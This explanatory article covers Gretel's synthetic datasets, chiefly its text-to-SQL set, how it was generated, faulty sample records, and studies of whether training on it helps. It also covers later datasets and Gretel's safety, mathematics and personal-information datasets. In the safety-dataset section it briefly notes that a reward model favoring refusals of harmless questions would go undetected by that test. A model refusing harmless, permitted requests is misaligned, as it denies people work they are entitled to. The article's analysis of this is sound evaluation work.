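# Gretel's open synthetic datasets for training and fine-tuning language models

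## What is Gretel's text-to-SQL dataset, and how was it made?

Gretel, a California company founded in 2020, sold software for producing synthetic data, and its team now does that work inside the chipmaker NVIDIA. Its chief executive, Ali Golshan, explained in Goldman's *Companies crave fresh data to train AI models* (2024) that the founders wanted developers to have useful data without exposing the people it describes.

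Synthetic data is generated by a model or program rather than collected from people or events. Goldman gives the example of a bank that wants data resembling its customer records. The bank describes the columns it needs, such as names, dates and account balances, and the software fills in millions of fictional rows.

In April 2024 Gretel used the same technology to address a different problem, the shortage of material for training language models. It published more than 100,000 machine-written examples on Hugging Face, a website where people share models and data. Each example pairs a question in ordinary English with a matching database query. Anyone may download them for free.

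### The task, and how researchers score it

SQL is the standard language of databases, and text-to-SQL means turning a question in ordinary language into an SQL query. If someone asks to see all employee salaries, the right output is `SELECT salary FROM employees`. A model needs the schema, a description of the database's tables and columns without their data, to know that the column is called `salary` and not, say, `base_pay`. Much of the mapping from question to query is regular. *TinySQL* (Harrasse, Quirke and colleagues, 2025) notes that "how many" usually becomes `COUNT` and "highest" becomes `ORDER BY` with `DESC`, for descending.

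The usual way to make a model better at this is supervised fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on example inputs paired with the desired outputs. Here the input is a schema plus a question and the desired output is the query. Rafiei, Heisler and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Align with My Task?*, define a loss that training tries to make as small as possible, averaged over all the records. For a single record it comes to

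$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i \mid x,\, y_{<i})$$

where *x* is the schema together with the question, *y* is the reference query, *n* is its length, and *p* is the probability that the model gives to the next piece of the query after seeing *x* and everything in the query before that point. Training steps through the reference query one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and adjusts the weights so that the model gives more probability to the token that comes next. A token to which the model already gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum; one at 0.1 adds 2.3. The formula has no term for whether the reference query is correct. A wrong query in the training set pulls the model towards itself exactly as hard as a right one, which is why the quality of the records matters so much.

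Grading the trained model is hard because SQL allows many ways of writing the same request. Google's *Fine-Tune Gemma using Hugging Face Transformers and QloRA*, a tutorial that trains one of Google's open models on Gretel's records, includes an example. The question is how many auto shows took place in the United States in 2019. The reference query filters by year and then by country, while the trained model's query filters by country and then by year. Both queries return 2, although their text differs.

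This counts as a success under execution accuracy, the share of generated queries that return the same result as the reference query when run. The metric can also count wrong queries as correct, because two queries that mean different things sometimes return the same result by chance. Rafiei and colleagues therefore also report exact match, which compares the queries clause by clause but rejects some correct ones.

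The standard text-to-SQL benchmarks are Spider and BIRD. Spider has 10,181 questions over 200 databases, and researchers still use it. For example, *Let Training Guide Selection* (September 2026) reports execution accuracy on it. BIRD is harder because its 95 real-world databases, from 37 domains, are larger and messier, and its queries join several tables or nest one query inside another. It has 9,428 training examples and 1,534 development examples.

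### The April 2024 release

Gretel (2024) announced the dataset on 4 April and called it the largest open-source text-to-SQL dataset. Within a year, *OmniSQL* (2025) introduced a larger one, with 2.5 million examples. Rafiei and colleagues report that Gretel's dataset has 100,000 training and 5,850 test examples across 100 subject domains.

The main reason to generate such data by machine is that annotating it by hand takes a lot of labour. According to Gretel, 11 Yale students spent 1,000 hours annotating the roughly 7,000 examples in Spider, or eight to nine minutes per example. At that pace, 100,000 examples would take one full-time worker about seven years.

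Gretel also presented its dataset's licence as an advantage. Spider has a copyleft licence, so anyone who publishes an adaptation must do so on the same or compatible terms. Gretel chose Apache 2.0, which lets a company build a modified version into a closed product as long as it keeps the required notices. It isn't settled whether a model counts as an adaptation of its training data, but a company using permissively licensed data doesn't need to resolve that question.

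A record has these parts. The field names are the ones in Google's tutorial code.

| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Question (`sql_prompt`) | A request in ordinary English |
| Schema (`sql_context`) | Statements that create the tables, in the printed examples with two or three rows of data per table |
| Query (`sql`) | The SQL that should answer the question |
| Explanation | A plain-English account of what the query does |
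| Labels | The type of task and the complexity of the SQL |

Most text-to-SQL datasets of the time had no explanations. Gretel intended its explanations to help end users understand what a query had done. Neurohive's short news item *Gretel* describes the labels, which let a developer select only the harder queries, for example, or only those of one type.

### How Navigator generated the records

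Gretel produced the whole dataset with Navigator, its system for generating datasets from a description, which was then in public preview. Yev Meyer, Gretel's chief scientist, told VentureBeat that Navigator combines software agents, privacy technology and several proprietary models, including a language model built for tables.

A job starts with a description of the data, which the user can give Gretel as a text prompt, a schema or a sample of existing rows. Gretel's entry in Microsoft's model catalogue includes a prompt for bank transactions that lists the columns: amounts between $1 and $10,000, a type that is either debit or credit, and a running balance after each transaction.

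Navigator then plans the work. Writing for Microsoft in *Introducing Gretel Navigator to Azure AI Foundry Model Catalog*, Dom_Rob (2025) explains that an agent splits the job into tasks because language models can handle only a limited amount of text at once. The agent passes work that language models do badly, such as exact arithmetic, to other tools. Another tool presumably calculates the running balance column, since it needs correct addition in every row.

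Models generated the rows in the dataset. According to Gretel's June 2024 release, the company trained its tabular model on public and proprietary data, including electronic health records, financial documents and market data. That may help explain how one system could generate plausible tables for 100 different subject areas.

All of this describes Navigator in general. Gretel's announcements and Meyer's press interviews give few details about the text-to-SQL run. They do not include the prompts, the names of the models that wrote the queries, the number of records the system discarded, or the checks a query had to pass before it entered the dataset. Meyer told VentureBeat that Gretel assesses the quality of every dataset it generates, but that does not establish whether anyone ran the SQL. By contrast, *NeMo Data Designer* (2026), which covers the tool that grew out of Navigator, reports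 that quality checks rejected about 68% of 300,000 text-to-SQL candidates.

The nearest thing to a published recipe belongs to another dataset. Dhruv Nathawani of Gretel, one of the creators of the 2024 set, also worked on *TinySQL*, a collection of simple queries for researchers who study the inner workings of models. For one part of it the team used Data Designer, the tool for building datasets column by column that Gretel developed within Navigator. Harrasse and colleagues print an abridged configuration, which works like this:

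1. Two "seed" columns hold fixed lists of values, for example 100 table names and 60 opening phrases such as "Retrieve the". Each new record starts from a combination of these, which keeps the output varied.
2. A language model invents column names that suit the table, selects some of them for the query and gives each a data type.
3. Further prompts produce the question, the statement that creates the table and the query, all of which have to fit what the earlier columns contain.
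4. A code validator checks the syntax, and further checks compare the query with the table and the question.

The question, schema and query fields in this part of *TinySQL* have the same names as in Gretel's 2024 dataset, so the two are probably similar in some ways. But this part covers only the most basic queries on one table, and it has not been established that Gretel built the earlier dataset the same way.

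### Valid SQL that misses the question

One of Gretel's records appears in BigDATAwire's *Gretel Open Sources 100,000 Text-to-SQL Samples*. The question asks for the names and prices of electronic products under $500, sorted from the highest price to the lowest. The article gives this query:

```sql
SELECT product_name, price
FROM products
WHERE category = 'Electronics' AND price < 500
```

The first line selects the two columns, the second names the table, and the third keeps only electronic products that cost less than $500. The query is valid and finds the right products, but it doesn't sort them as the question asked. That would take `ORDER BY price DESC` at the end, because SQL doesn't guarantee the order of the rows without it. If the table holds headphones at $80, a tablet at $320 and a monitor at $240, the user asked for the tablet first, then the monitor, then the headphones, but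 may get them in any order.

The query in BigDATAwire lacks the closing semicolon that both records in Google's tutorial have, so someone may have accidentally left out the last line when copying it for the article.

One of the records that Google prints in full contains a clear error. It has a table of salespeople and a table of timber sales, and the task is to list the total volume each salesperson sold, sorted by salesperson. The reference query adds up the volumes correctly but sorts by total volume, largest first.

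A second fault is that the query refers to `salesperson_id` without specifying a table, though both tables have a column with that name. Most database systems will not run a query with an ambiguous column name, but a syntax checker would accept it because the grammar is valid. So if Gretel ran its queries before release, the check did not catch this one.

If somebody fixed the ambiguous name but not the sorting, the query would still be wrong, but running it on the record's sample data would not reveal the error. In that data, John Doe, number 1, sold 270 units and Jane Smith, number 2, sold 180, so Doe comes first whether the results are sorted by volume or by salesperson number. The wrong query would return the same table as a correct one and pass a test of execution accuracy. Rafiei and colleagues warn about this kind of chance agreement, which happens easily when a table has two rows.

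The three printed records show that faults of this sort got into the published data, though the auto-show record is sound. Three records are far too few to estimate an error rate.

### The comparison with sql-create-context

Gretel offers a comparison with sql-create-context, an older open dataset, as evidence of its dataset's quality. LlamaIndex, which makes software for language-model applications, describes sql-create-context as a mix of Spider and WikiSQL, an early collection of questions about single tables from Wikipedia. Copies of sql-create-context on Hugging Face have 78,600 rows, so it is roughly similar in size to Gretel's dataset.

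The test used an LLM judge, a language model that scores the quality of data or another model's answers. In the chart Gretel gave VentureBeat, its dataset scored higher by 54.6% on compliance with SQL standards, 34.5% on SQL correctness and 8.5% on following instructions.

In its release, Gretel attributes the scoring to "an independent service" and refers readers to its blog for the full evaluation. VentureBeat gives the three margins without the scores behind them, which makes them hard to interpret. If they are relative gains on, say, a five-point scale, rises from 2.0 to 3.1 and from 3.0 to 4.6 would both be close to 54.6%, but the first would still leave a mediocre dataset. A wide margin over sql-create-context on SQL standards could mean that Gretel's queries are excellent or that the older ones are sloppy.

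The smallest margin matters most, because the reader's first concern is probably whether a query correctly answers the question.

The timber query doesn't match its instructions, and neither does the electronics query if BigDATAwire copied it accurately. Gretel's lead on following instructions was 8.5%.

A judge's score also differs from execution accuracy because the judge model reads the question and the query but doesn't run the query. It can catch a missing `ORDER BY` that a test on two rows would never reveal, but miss an ambiguous column name that a database would reject. It may also favor the kind of text produced by the models that wrote the data. That could help Gretel's dataset, which was entirely machine-written, while the other dataset drew partly on the work of Spider's human annotators.

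Running the queries could not have replaced the judge, though. Execution accuracy requires a reference query to compare against, and in a training record the query is itself the reference. Running it shows only that it executes, not that it answers the question. That has to be judged by reading it, and for 100,000 records a language model is about the only practical option. Google Cloud also uses LLM judges to evaluate text-to-SQL.

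It makes sense to do both, but execution is awkward with Gretel's records because their tables hold a handful of rows at most. *Arctic-Text2SQL-R1* (Yao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes the schemas as having no data at all.

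## Do models get better when trained on the text-to-SQL dataset?

Models trained on Gretel's records usually write SQL that looks more like Gretel's, which helps if they will be used on similar questions. There is less evidence that the training improves scores on outside benchmarks. The best evidence is a gain of about 1.5 points, which came after a team at the database company Snowflake had reworked the records and discarded almost 90% of them.

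### Who uses the dataset

Google's Gemma tutorial uses the dataset to teach fine-tuning. The code loads a copy uploaded by the Hugging Face user philschmid, not Gretel's original. The text gives the sample size as 10,000, but the code takes the first 1,250 records and holds back a fifth for testing, so the model trains on 1,000. The tutorial ends with one answer from the trained model, the auto-show query. It gives no accuracy score and no answer from the untrained model, so it doesn't show whether the data helped.

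Researchers at Amazon used far more of the dataset to train a data analysis model with 12 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts (*CODDLLM*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Of the model's 121,800 text-to-SQL training examples, 105,800 came from Gretel, about 9,000 from BIRD and 7,000 from Spider. Gretel's training and test sets together have 105,850 examples, so the team probably trained on both, which would make Gretel's test set useless for evaluating this model.

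CoddLLM scored 78.1% on Spider and 37.1% on BIRD, up from 65.2% and 27.0% for the model it started from. Much of the training did not involve Gretel's data. Training first on millions of questions and answers about data analysis raised the scores to 68.3% and 29.1%, and adding task-specific examples raised them to 77.2% and 35.6%. Those examples include Gretel's, but also the training questions from Spider and BIRD, which would be expected to help on those two tests. Zhang and colleagues report no run that left out only Gretel's records, so it is unknown how much those records contributed to the gain.

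### Does the training data resemble the test?

Rafiei and colleagues wanted to predict whether a dataset would improve a model before training the model on it. They studied nine open models from four families: CodeLlama (7 and 13 billion parameters, or 7B and 13B), Qwen2 (0.5B, 1.5B and 7B), DeepSeek-Coder (6.7B) and Qwen2.5-Coder (3B, 7B and 14B). The datasets were Spider, BIRD, Gretel's, and a random sample of Gretel's the same size as BIRD's training set.

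Their hypothesis is that fine-tuning mainly teaches a model the structure of queries. To isolate the structure, they parse each query and remove the table names, column names and values. The electronics query from the previous section becomes roughly this:

```sql
SELECT , FROM WHERE = AND <
```

A query for the names and ages of sales staff under 30 would have the same template. Gretel's training set contains 61% of the distinct templates in its own test set, but only 2% of those in BIRD's development set. BIRD's training set likewise contains 2% of the templates in Gretel's test set.

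Long templates rarely match exactly, even when they have a lot in common. The researchers therefore also cut them into runs of 1 to 15 tokens and count how often each run occurs. They then compare two sets of queries with

$$D=\sum_{r} p_r\,(\log p_r-\log q_r), \qquad A=e^{-D/c}$$

where *p*<sub>*r*</sub> is the share of run *r* among all the runs in the test queries and *q*<sub>*r*</sub> its share in the other set. A run that makes up 10% of both sets adds nothing to the divergence *D*. If it makes up 10% of the test but 1% of the training data, it adds 0.1 × log 10, or about 0.23. The alignment score *A* is 1 for identical distributions, and the researchers chose the constant *c* so that it doesn't fall below 1/e, about 0.37.

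A high score isn't enough to make a dataset useful, because the model may already write queries like those in the test. So the paper defines an alignment ratio:

$$\text{alignment ratio}=\frac{A(\text{test},\ \text{training data})}{A(\text{test},\ \text{model's own queries before training})}$$

A ratio above 1 means the training data is closer to the test than the model is, so the model has room to improve. If the ratio is below 1, training may move the model further from the test. For CodeLlama 13B and Gretel's own test, the ratio is 0.88/0.64, or about 1.38. The table gives the ratios for training on Gretel's data, calculated from the paper's alignment scores.

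| Model | Gretel's test | Spider | BIRD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 13B | 1.38 | 1.17 | 1.02 |
| Qwen2 7B | 1.29 | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 1.24 | 0.76 | 0.78 |

By this measure, Gretel's data could help an older model like CodeLlama 13B on all three tests, though only slightly on BIRD. Qwen2.5-Coder 14B already writes queries that are closer to those in Spider and BIRD than Gretel's records are.

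The ratio favors large datasets because they contain more of the rare patterns. With the small sample of Gretel's data, which has fewer than 10,000 records, the ratio for CodeLlama 13B drops to 1.11 on Gretel's test and 0.86 on BIRD. But training on the sample raised the model's alignment almost as much as training on the full set did. Alignment with Gretel's test rose by 0.11 instead of 0.13, and alignment with BIRD rose by 0.02 in both cases.

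Rafiei and colleagues report a correlation between the ratio and changes in execution accuracy of 0.624 for CodeLlama and 0.540 for Qwen2, both statistically significant. For Qwen2.5-Coder the correlation is only 0.029, and training changed the accuracy of those models by less than 1% in either direction. The researchers attribute this to the models having already learned SQL so well that fine-tuning had little to add.

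The samples are small. The reported correlations and p-values imply 12 data points for CodeLlama, 15 for Qwen2 and 9 for Qwen2.5-Coder. Three models trained on BIRD and tested on three datasets would also produce nine points, and the paper's tables on the effects of training with Gretel's data cover only CodeLlama and Qwen2, so Qwen2.5-Coder was probably not trained on Gretel's data in this study. The lack of correlation is a reason to doubt that fine-tuning helps strong models much, but it isn't direct evidence about this dataset.

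Training on Gretel's data also lowered alignment with BIRD by 0.13 for Qwen2 0.5B and by 0.09 for Qwen2 1.5B, but raised it by 0.06 for Qwen2 7B.

The paper shows such drift in the opposite direction, in models trained on BIRD and tested on Gretel's questions. The researchers looked at questions that Qwen2 7B answered correctly before training and incorrectly afterwards. In its answers to these, the number of queries that select a column along with a sum, such as the total balance of each customer, fell from 129 to 13, while the number that return only a sum, such as the total balance of all customers together, rose from 63 to 209. The model had learned this pattern from BIRD's training set, which has 1,168 sum-only queries and 35 that also select a column, and applied it to questions where it was wrong.

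*FALCON* (2026) reports a similar pattern with a different synthetic dataset. A 1.5B model trained on 5,500 Spider examples reproduced 31.2% of Spider's test queries exactly, but 0.1% of FALCON's. The same model trained on 5,500 FALCON examples reproduced 1.1% of Spider's. But exact match scores drop when queries differ only in style. On the paper's execution measure, the FALCON-trained model scored 72.7% on Spider and the Spider-trained model scored 49.7%, so some of the benefit of training on data that matches the test may be only stylistic.

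Alignment also doesn't measure whether a query answers its question. The timber query that sorts by volume instead of by salesperson is ordinary SQL, so a dataset full of such mistakes could still score high.

### Snowflake's reworked version

Yao and colleagues at Snowflake did have a way to check answers, because they trained their Arctic-Text2SQL-R1 models by running queries. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts and receives rewards, instead of supervised fine-tuning. For each question the model writes 16 queries. A program runs each of them, compares the result with that of the reference query and assigns a reward:

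$$R=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the results match}\\ 0.1 & \text{if the query runs but the results differ}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Training then makes the queries that beat the group's average reward more likely and the others less likely. Suppose 4 of the 16 queries are right and the other 12 run but are wrong. The average reward is 0.325, so the right queries score 0.675 above it and the others 0.225 below. If all 16 run but are wrong, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them.

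The model doesn't have to copy the wording of the reference query, only return the same result. A wrong reference still does damage, because it rewards the model for wrong answers. And an empty table is useless here, since almost any query on it returns nothing. According to Yao and colleagues, Gretel's schemas came without data, so they prepared the records in four steps:

1. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write five rows for each table. If the reference query then returned nothing, they tried again, for up to eight rounds.
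2. They added distractor tables, plausible but irrelevant tables from the same subject area, until the number of tables per database resembled that in Spider and BIRD.
3. They kept only queries that ran, returned a result and were longer than 160 characters.
4. They had their best 32B model attempt each remaining question ten times and kept the question only if at least one attempt was correct.

This left 11,811 examples, about 11% of Gretel's total. Some of their queries may differ from Gretel's originals, because GPT-4o was also instructed to modify queries where necessary so that they would run in SQLite, a widely used database engine.

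The electronics query has fewer than 90 characters, so it would have failed the length test. The timber query is long enough, but SQLite would reject its ambiguous column name. If GPT-4o fixed the name but not the sorting, the last step would determine whether the record was kept. A competent model would probably sort by salesperson, as the question asks. If the comparison took row order into account and none of the ten attempts matched the wrongly sorted result, the record would be removed.

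So the last filter can catch a wrong query without anyone reading it. But it also throws out correct records that are too hard for the 32B model, and it can't distinguish them from wrong ones.

The researchers then trained a 14B model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, on three mixtures. The scores are execution accuracy in percent.

| Training data | BIRD | Spider |
|---|---|---|
| BIRD and Spider | 64.9 | 86.8 |
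| BIRD, Spider and Gretel after step 3 | 64.6 | 86.4 |
| BIRD, Spider and Gretel after step 4 | 66.5 | 88.3 |

The 0.3-point drop in the second row is about five of BIRD's 1,534 development questions. Yao and colleagues describe it as a loss, but the safer reading is that the unfiltered records made no difference.

The gain in the third row is 1.6 points on BIRD (about 25 questions) and 1.5 on Spider (about 32). A score near 65% on BIRD's 1,534 questions has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so the improvement there could be luck. Chance is less likely to explain similar gains on both benchmarks, but the paper gives only one score for each mixture, and repeated runs would have been more convincing.

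The comparison is most informative about the filter. With the same source and preparation, filtering added 1.9 points on both tests. This doesn't prove that removing bad records helped, because the filtered set is also smaller, so questions from BIRD and Spider make up a larger share of the training data. A random cut to 11,811 examples would have tested this. *Let Training Guide Selection* includes such a control, deleting examples at random at the same rate as its own filter. That filter removed about a fifth of a pool of 34,636 synthetic examples, and training on the rest scored 0.9 points higher on Spider than training on the whole pool.

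The comparison can't show how much of the gain came from Gretel's data. The third mixture combines Gretel's questions and schemas with GPT-4o's rows and corrections and Snowflake's distractor tables, and a larger model selected which questions to keep. To isolate the effect of Gretel's data, the researchers would have had to put another synthetic dataset through the same steps. They tried filtered examples from a larger dataset, SynSQL-2.5M, but found the first attempts inconclusive.

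It is also unclear whether the benefit extends to larger models. A 32B model trained on the third mixture scored 64.9 on BIRD and 87.7 on Spider, below the 14B model, and the paper has no 32B run without Gretel's data for comparison.

In a wider test, a 7B model trained on BIRD alone averaged 54.3 over six benchmarks, and adding Spider's training data and Gretel's filtered records raised the average to 55.7. The score on BIRD itself hardly changed, from 67.6 to 67.7. The largest gains were 3.0 points on Spider 2.0, where only 135 questions were used, and 2.8 on Spider-DK, a variant of Spider. These results favor Gretel's data, but the improvement can't be attributed to it alone because Spider's data was added at the same time.

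The finished 32B model scored 71.8% on BIRD's hidden test set in May 2025, leading the leaderboard for single models. Its training data included Gretel's filtered records, but other choices raised its score more. The team improved the 32B model's score on BIRD's development set from 64.9% to 70.5% without changing the training data, by letting the model learn from fresh attempts throughout training, starting from a stronger model and rewriting the prompt.

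### Larger datasets since 2024

That stronger starting model was OmniSQL, which was trained on SynSQL-2.5M. That dataset overtook Gretel's in size. It has 2,544,390 examples, 24 times as many as Gretel's, and covers 16,583 synthetic databases.

To build the dataset, the *OmniSQL* team started from tables found on the web and had language models invent a database around each one, with about ten tables on average. The models then wrote 300 queries per database at four levels of difficulty. The team ran these queries, removed those that failed, and kept only one from each group that differed only in their values, which cut about 5 million queries to 2.5 million. A model then wrote a question for each remaining query. The team had the queries written first because describing a query accurately is easier than writing one to fit a question. Three graduate students checked 1,000 examples and passed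 97% of the questions and 89% of the queries.

There is some evidence that this breadth helps on unfamiliar databases. A 7B Qwen2.5-Coder model fine-tuned only on Spider and BIRD scored 43.8% on ScienceBenchmark, a set of questions about scientific databases, and 31.4% on EHRSQL, which covers hospital records. The 7B version of OmniSQL scored 50.2% on ScienceBenchmark and 34.9% on EHRSQL.

SynSQL's databases are still invented, but Wolff, Gomm and Hulsebos (2025) built *SQaLe* from 22,989 schemas that people had written for actual software. They had a language model extend these schemas in the same style and kept the intermediate versions. The resulting dataset has 135,875 schemas and 517,676 examples, about five times as many examples as Gretel's.

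The databases in SQaLe are also much larger, with a median of 91 tables. The three Gretel records printed by Google and BigDATAwire involve one or two tables each, so the model hardly has to search for the right table. Snowflake added distractor tables to try to fix this. Wolff and colleagues ran every SQaLe query against its schema and checked 300 examples by hand. They expect larger and more varied data to produce better models, but they don't test this in their paper by training one.

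Other researchers have used fewer, more carefully chosen examples. *COAL-SQL* (2026) starts with 3,000 training examples from BIRD and adds 3,500 synthetic ones based on gaps in coverage and the model's failures. The resulting training set is about a sixteenth of the size of Gretel's. The paper also reports data efficiency, measured as the improvement on BIRD relative to the amount of training data.

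## What are Gretel's other open datasets, and how have they been used?

Gretel published at least seven more open datasets by the end of 2024. Outside researchers have used the safety and financial-document datasets in published experiments, but there is little evidence that they have used the others.

| Dataset | Date (2024) | Size | Content | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial documents | 12 June | 55,940 records | Fictional documents in seven languages, with personal information marked | Training and testing software that finds personal information |
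| Multilingual prompts | 3 July | 1,250 prompts | Prompts in seven languages | Use with chatbots |
| Patient events | 30 July (last update) | About 7,350 rows | Medical events | Unconfirmed |
| Grade-school mathematics | 12 September | Unconfirmed | Word problems modelled on GSM8K, with reasoning | Training and testing reasoning |
| Masking of personal information | 31 October | Unconfirmed | Document excerpts from many industries | Training software that finds personal and health information |
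| Python code for finance | 25 November | Unconfirmed | Requests in ordinary language with matching code | Training models to write financial software |
| Safety alignment | 13 December | 8,361 records | Prompts, each with a response and a safe response | Training and testing models for safety |

Most of the dates are when Gretel announced the datasets, according to Plushcap, a site that indexes company blog posts. The patient dataset's size and update date come from Hugging Face. Two weeks after the update, Gretel published a guide to synthesizing private patient data, so the dataset may have been sample material for Gretel's software. According to Plushcap, a language model checked the translations of the multilingual prompts for accuracy, fluency and consistency.

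None of these datasets seems to have matched the text-to-SQL dataset's early popularity. In mid-2024, Hugging Face showed 3,500 downloads and 335 likes for the text-to-SQL dataset, compared with 407 downloads and 24 likes for the financial documents dataset, which was then new. Around the start of 2025, the safety dataset had 555 downloads and 9 likes, and the patient dataset had 63 downloads and 3 likes.

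### The safety dataset

In Amazon's registry of open data, Gretel (2024) describes the safety dataset as 8,361 records, each with a prompt, a response and a safe response. Each record also has a risk category, safety scores, the judge's reasoning and estimates of the probability of harm. There are 6,000 records for training, 1,200 for validation and 1,161 for testing.

The models that wrote the data include IBM's Granite 3.0 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral Nemo, all under the Apache 2.0 licence. The licence is a practical advantage because some AI companies forbid customers to train competing models on their models' output. The registry entry doesn't specify which model wrote which part or which one acted as judge.

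A record like this converts easily into a preference pair, which consists of a prompt, a preferred answer (the safe response) and a rejected answer (the original response). For example, if the prompt is a request for ways to keep people of a certain nationality from renting a flat, the original response might offer tips, while the safe response might explain that this is illegal and suggest lawful ways to choose a tenant.

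Developers use such pairs to train reward models, which score a language model's answers during training so that it learns to write more of the kind that score well. For each pair, the reward model gives both answers a score *s*, and the difference is the margin:

$$\Delta = s(\text{preferred answer}) - s(\text{rejected answer})$$

A common training method minimizes log(1 + e<sup>−Δ</sup>), where Δ is the preferred answer's score minus the other answer's. This loss is about 0.13 if the preferred answer scores 2 points higher and about 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower, so training pushes the scores towards the right order. When the pairs serve as a test, the reward model is right if Δ is positive, regardless of its size, and random guessing would get 50%.

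In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) tested 27 reward models this way and studied five closely. The table shows how often each of the five preferred the safe response, in percent, and its score on RewardBench, the standard test of reward models.

| Reward model | RewardBench | All Gretel pairs | Discrimination pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-8B | 92.8 | 92.2 | 85.7 |
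| INF-ORM-70B | 95.0 | 88.3 | 81.4 |
| InternLM2-7B | 87.6 | 87.9 | At least 76 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 90.5 | 84.8 | 76.4 |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 83.2 | 84.0 | 76.4 |

The model with the highest RewardBench score, INF-ORM-70B, came second on Gretel's pairs. Across the 24 models with published results, though, RewardBench scores predicted accuracy on the paper's tests of safety, morality and ethics well, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

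Every model in the table except InternLM2-7B scored lowest on discrimination out of the five risk categories. ArmoRM-8B, for example, scored 76.4% on discrimination and 90.5% in its best category. The discrimination category has only 161 pairs, so the 76.4% score has a standard error of about 3.3 points, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 14 points.

Ghazaryan and Dönmez conclude that safety training carries over less well to discrimination than to more explicitly forbidden kinds of harm. Their test of stereotypes partly supports this, because leading reward models avoided stereotypes about race and religion but preferred them for gender and profession. Another possibility is that Gretel's discrimination pairs are less clear-cut or more often mislabelled, which someone could check by reading all 161.

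Ghazaryan and Dönmez count 1,183 pairs in the test split, 22 more than Gretel lists in the registry. Hugging Face showed about 16,700 rows for the whole dataset, twice the registry's total, so the copy there may contain a second version with a slightly different split.

### What machine-written answers can test

The labels in this test come from Gretel's pipeline, so Skywork-8B's score of 92.2% means it agreed with the pipeline on about 1,091 pairs. The score doesn't measure whether people would find the model's choices safe.

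Some of the labels could be wrong or meaningless. Ghazaryan and Dönmez turned every test record into a pair, but models like Qwen2.5 7B often refuse harmful requests. If the original response was already a refusal, the reward model had to choose between two safe answers. A researcher could use the dataset's harm probabilities to repeat the test with only the records whose original response was clearly harmful.

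Style is another concern. If the safe responses tend to be longer or to open with a warning, a reward model could choose correctly based on those features instead of harmfulness. Measuring how often a crude rule such as "pick the longer answer" selects the safe response would show how much this matters.

The test also can't detect excessive caution. The safe response is always the right choice, so a reward model that favored refusals even for harmless questions could score 100%. A developer would need a second test, with harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

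Test design can affect scores. In the paper, INF-ORM-70B was right on 41.7% of pairs about utilitarian ethics when the prompt was a fixed question, and on 69.3% when the prompt asked for a pleasant situation. Gretel's records are less exposed to this problem because they already consist of a prompt and answers to it.

Comparisons between reward models are more trustworthy than the scores themselves because all the models were tested on the same pairs. But a model that is more sensitive to style could still have an unfair advantage.

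### The mathematics dataset

GSM8K is OpenAI's widely used collection of grade-school word problems. Watson (2024) writes in *GSM-Symbolic* that a synthetic version is worth making because training on the original problems spoils GSM8K as a test, and because new problems can be harder and involve more steps. Dom_Rob adds that Gretel's problems have difficulty labels and feature a broader range of people and situations.

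Gretel generated the data with a technique called Reflection, in which a model reasons step by step and records its reflections before giving a final answer. For example, if a shop sells three boxes of 12 pencils and a customer returns five, a bare answer would be 31, while a record with reflections might also include a check that returns reduce the total. Watson (2024) hoped that such examples would make models better at multi-step problems.

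The evidence for the dataset's quality comes from Gretel. GPT-4o rated Gretel's output higher than ordinary output from Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, in 92.3% of comparisons for complexity and 82.7% for educational value. Neither figure measures whether the answers are correct, which is a serious omission because models make more mistakes on harder problems.

Gretel also checked whether models that do well on the synthetic problems do well on GSM8K, and Plushcap describes the relationship as strong. Scores on the synthetic problems correlated most closely with GSM8K scores, but almost as closely with scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Stronger models tend to do better on almost any test, so this is only modest evidence that the problems test mathematical reasoning in particular, and it doesn't show that training on them helps.

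The training results Watson reports for the text-to-SQL dataset include improvements of more than 36% on BIRD for CodeLlama and more than 300% on BIRD's hardest problems for Phi-3 and Llama 3.1. Watson doesn't give the scores behind these gains or behind the lead over sql-create-context. The article includes no training results for the mathematics dataset, and no outside study appears to have trained or tested a model on it.

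### The personal-information datasets

Software that removes personal information from a document has to find it first. It is trained to do this on text in which every name, address or account number is marked. In "Pay Ana Ruiz by Friday", the characters "Ana Ruiz" would be labeled "name".

Gretel's synthetic financial documents come in 100 formats and contain 29 types of personal information (Watson, 2024, *Gretel Unlocks PII Detection with Synthetic Financial Document Dataset*). They are written in English, Spanish, French, German, Italian, Dutch and Swedish. Jha (2026) reports in *PIIBench* that Gretel used an LLM judge to validate the data. Jha merged the dataset into a benchmark of about 2.4 million records, 2.4% of which come from Gretel.

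The most informative test is by Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, who compared tools for finding personal information on 32 benchmarks. The measure is F1, which combines precision, the share of marked items that are right, with recall, the share of true items that the tool finds:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

OpenAI's Privacy Filter, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, had a precision of 0.638 and a recall of 0.490 on Gretel's English documents, for an F1 of 0.554. The table compares Privacy Filter with other tools on the same documents, including XLM-RoBERTa, an older multilingual model that Uppala trained on increasing amounts of Gretel's data.

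| Tool | F1 |
|---|---|
| Presidio, Microsoft's open-source tool | 0.388 |
| GLiNER, a small model that finds whatever types the user names | 0.502 |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 0.554 |
| GPT-4o | 0.576 |
| XLM-RoBERTa, 100 training examples | 0.288 |
| XLM-RoBERTa, 500 examples | 0.676 |
| XLM-RoBERTa, 1,000 examples | 0.732 |
| XLM-RoBERTa, full English training set | 0.855 |

With 500 training examples, the older model, XLM-RoBERTa, outscored both the Privacy Filter and GPT-4o. Training on the data clearly helped, but the comparison favors XLM-RoBERTa because Uppala required the Privacy Filter to match the exact boundaries of each item, while XLM-RoBERTa only had to overlap with it.

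XLM-RoBERTa could also learn what Gretel counts as personal information. The Privacy Filter often missed employers' names and descriptions of benefits, which Gretel labels as personal information. Whether an employer's name is private depends partly on the definition used, and a tool with a different definition scores lower here even if it works as intended.

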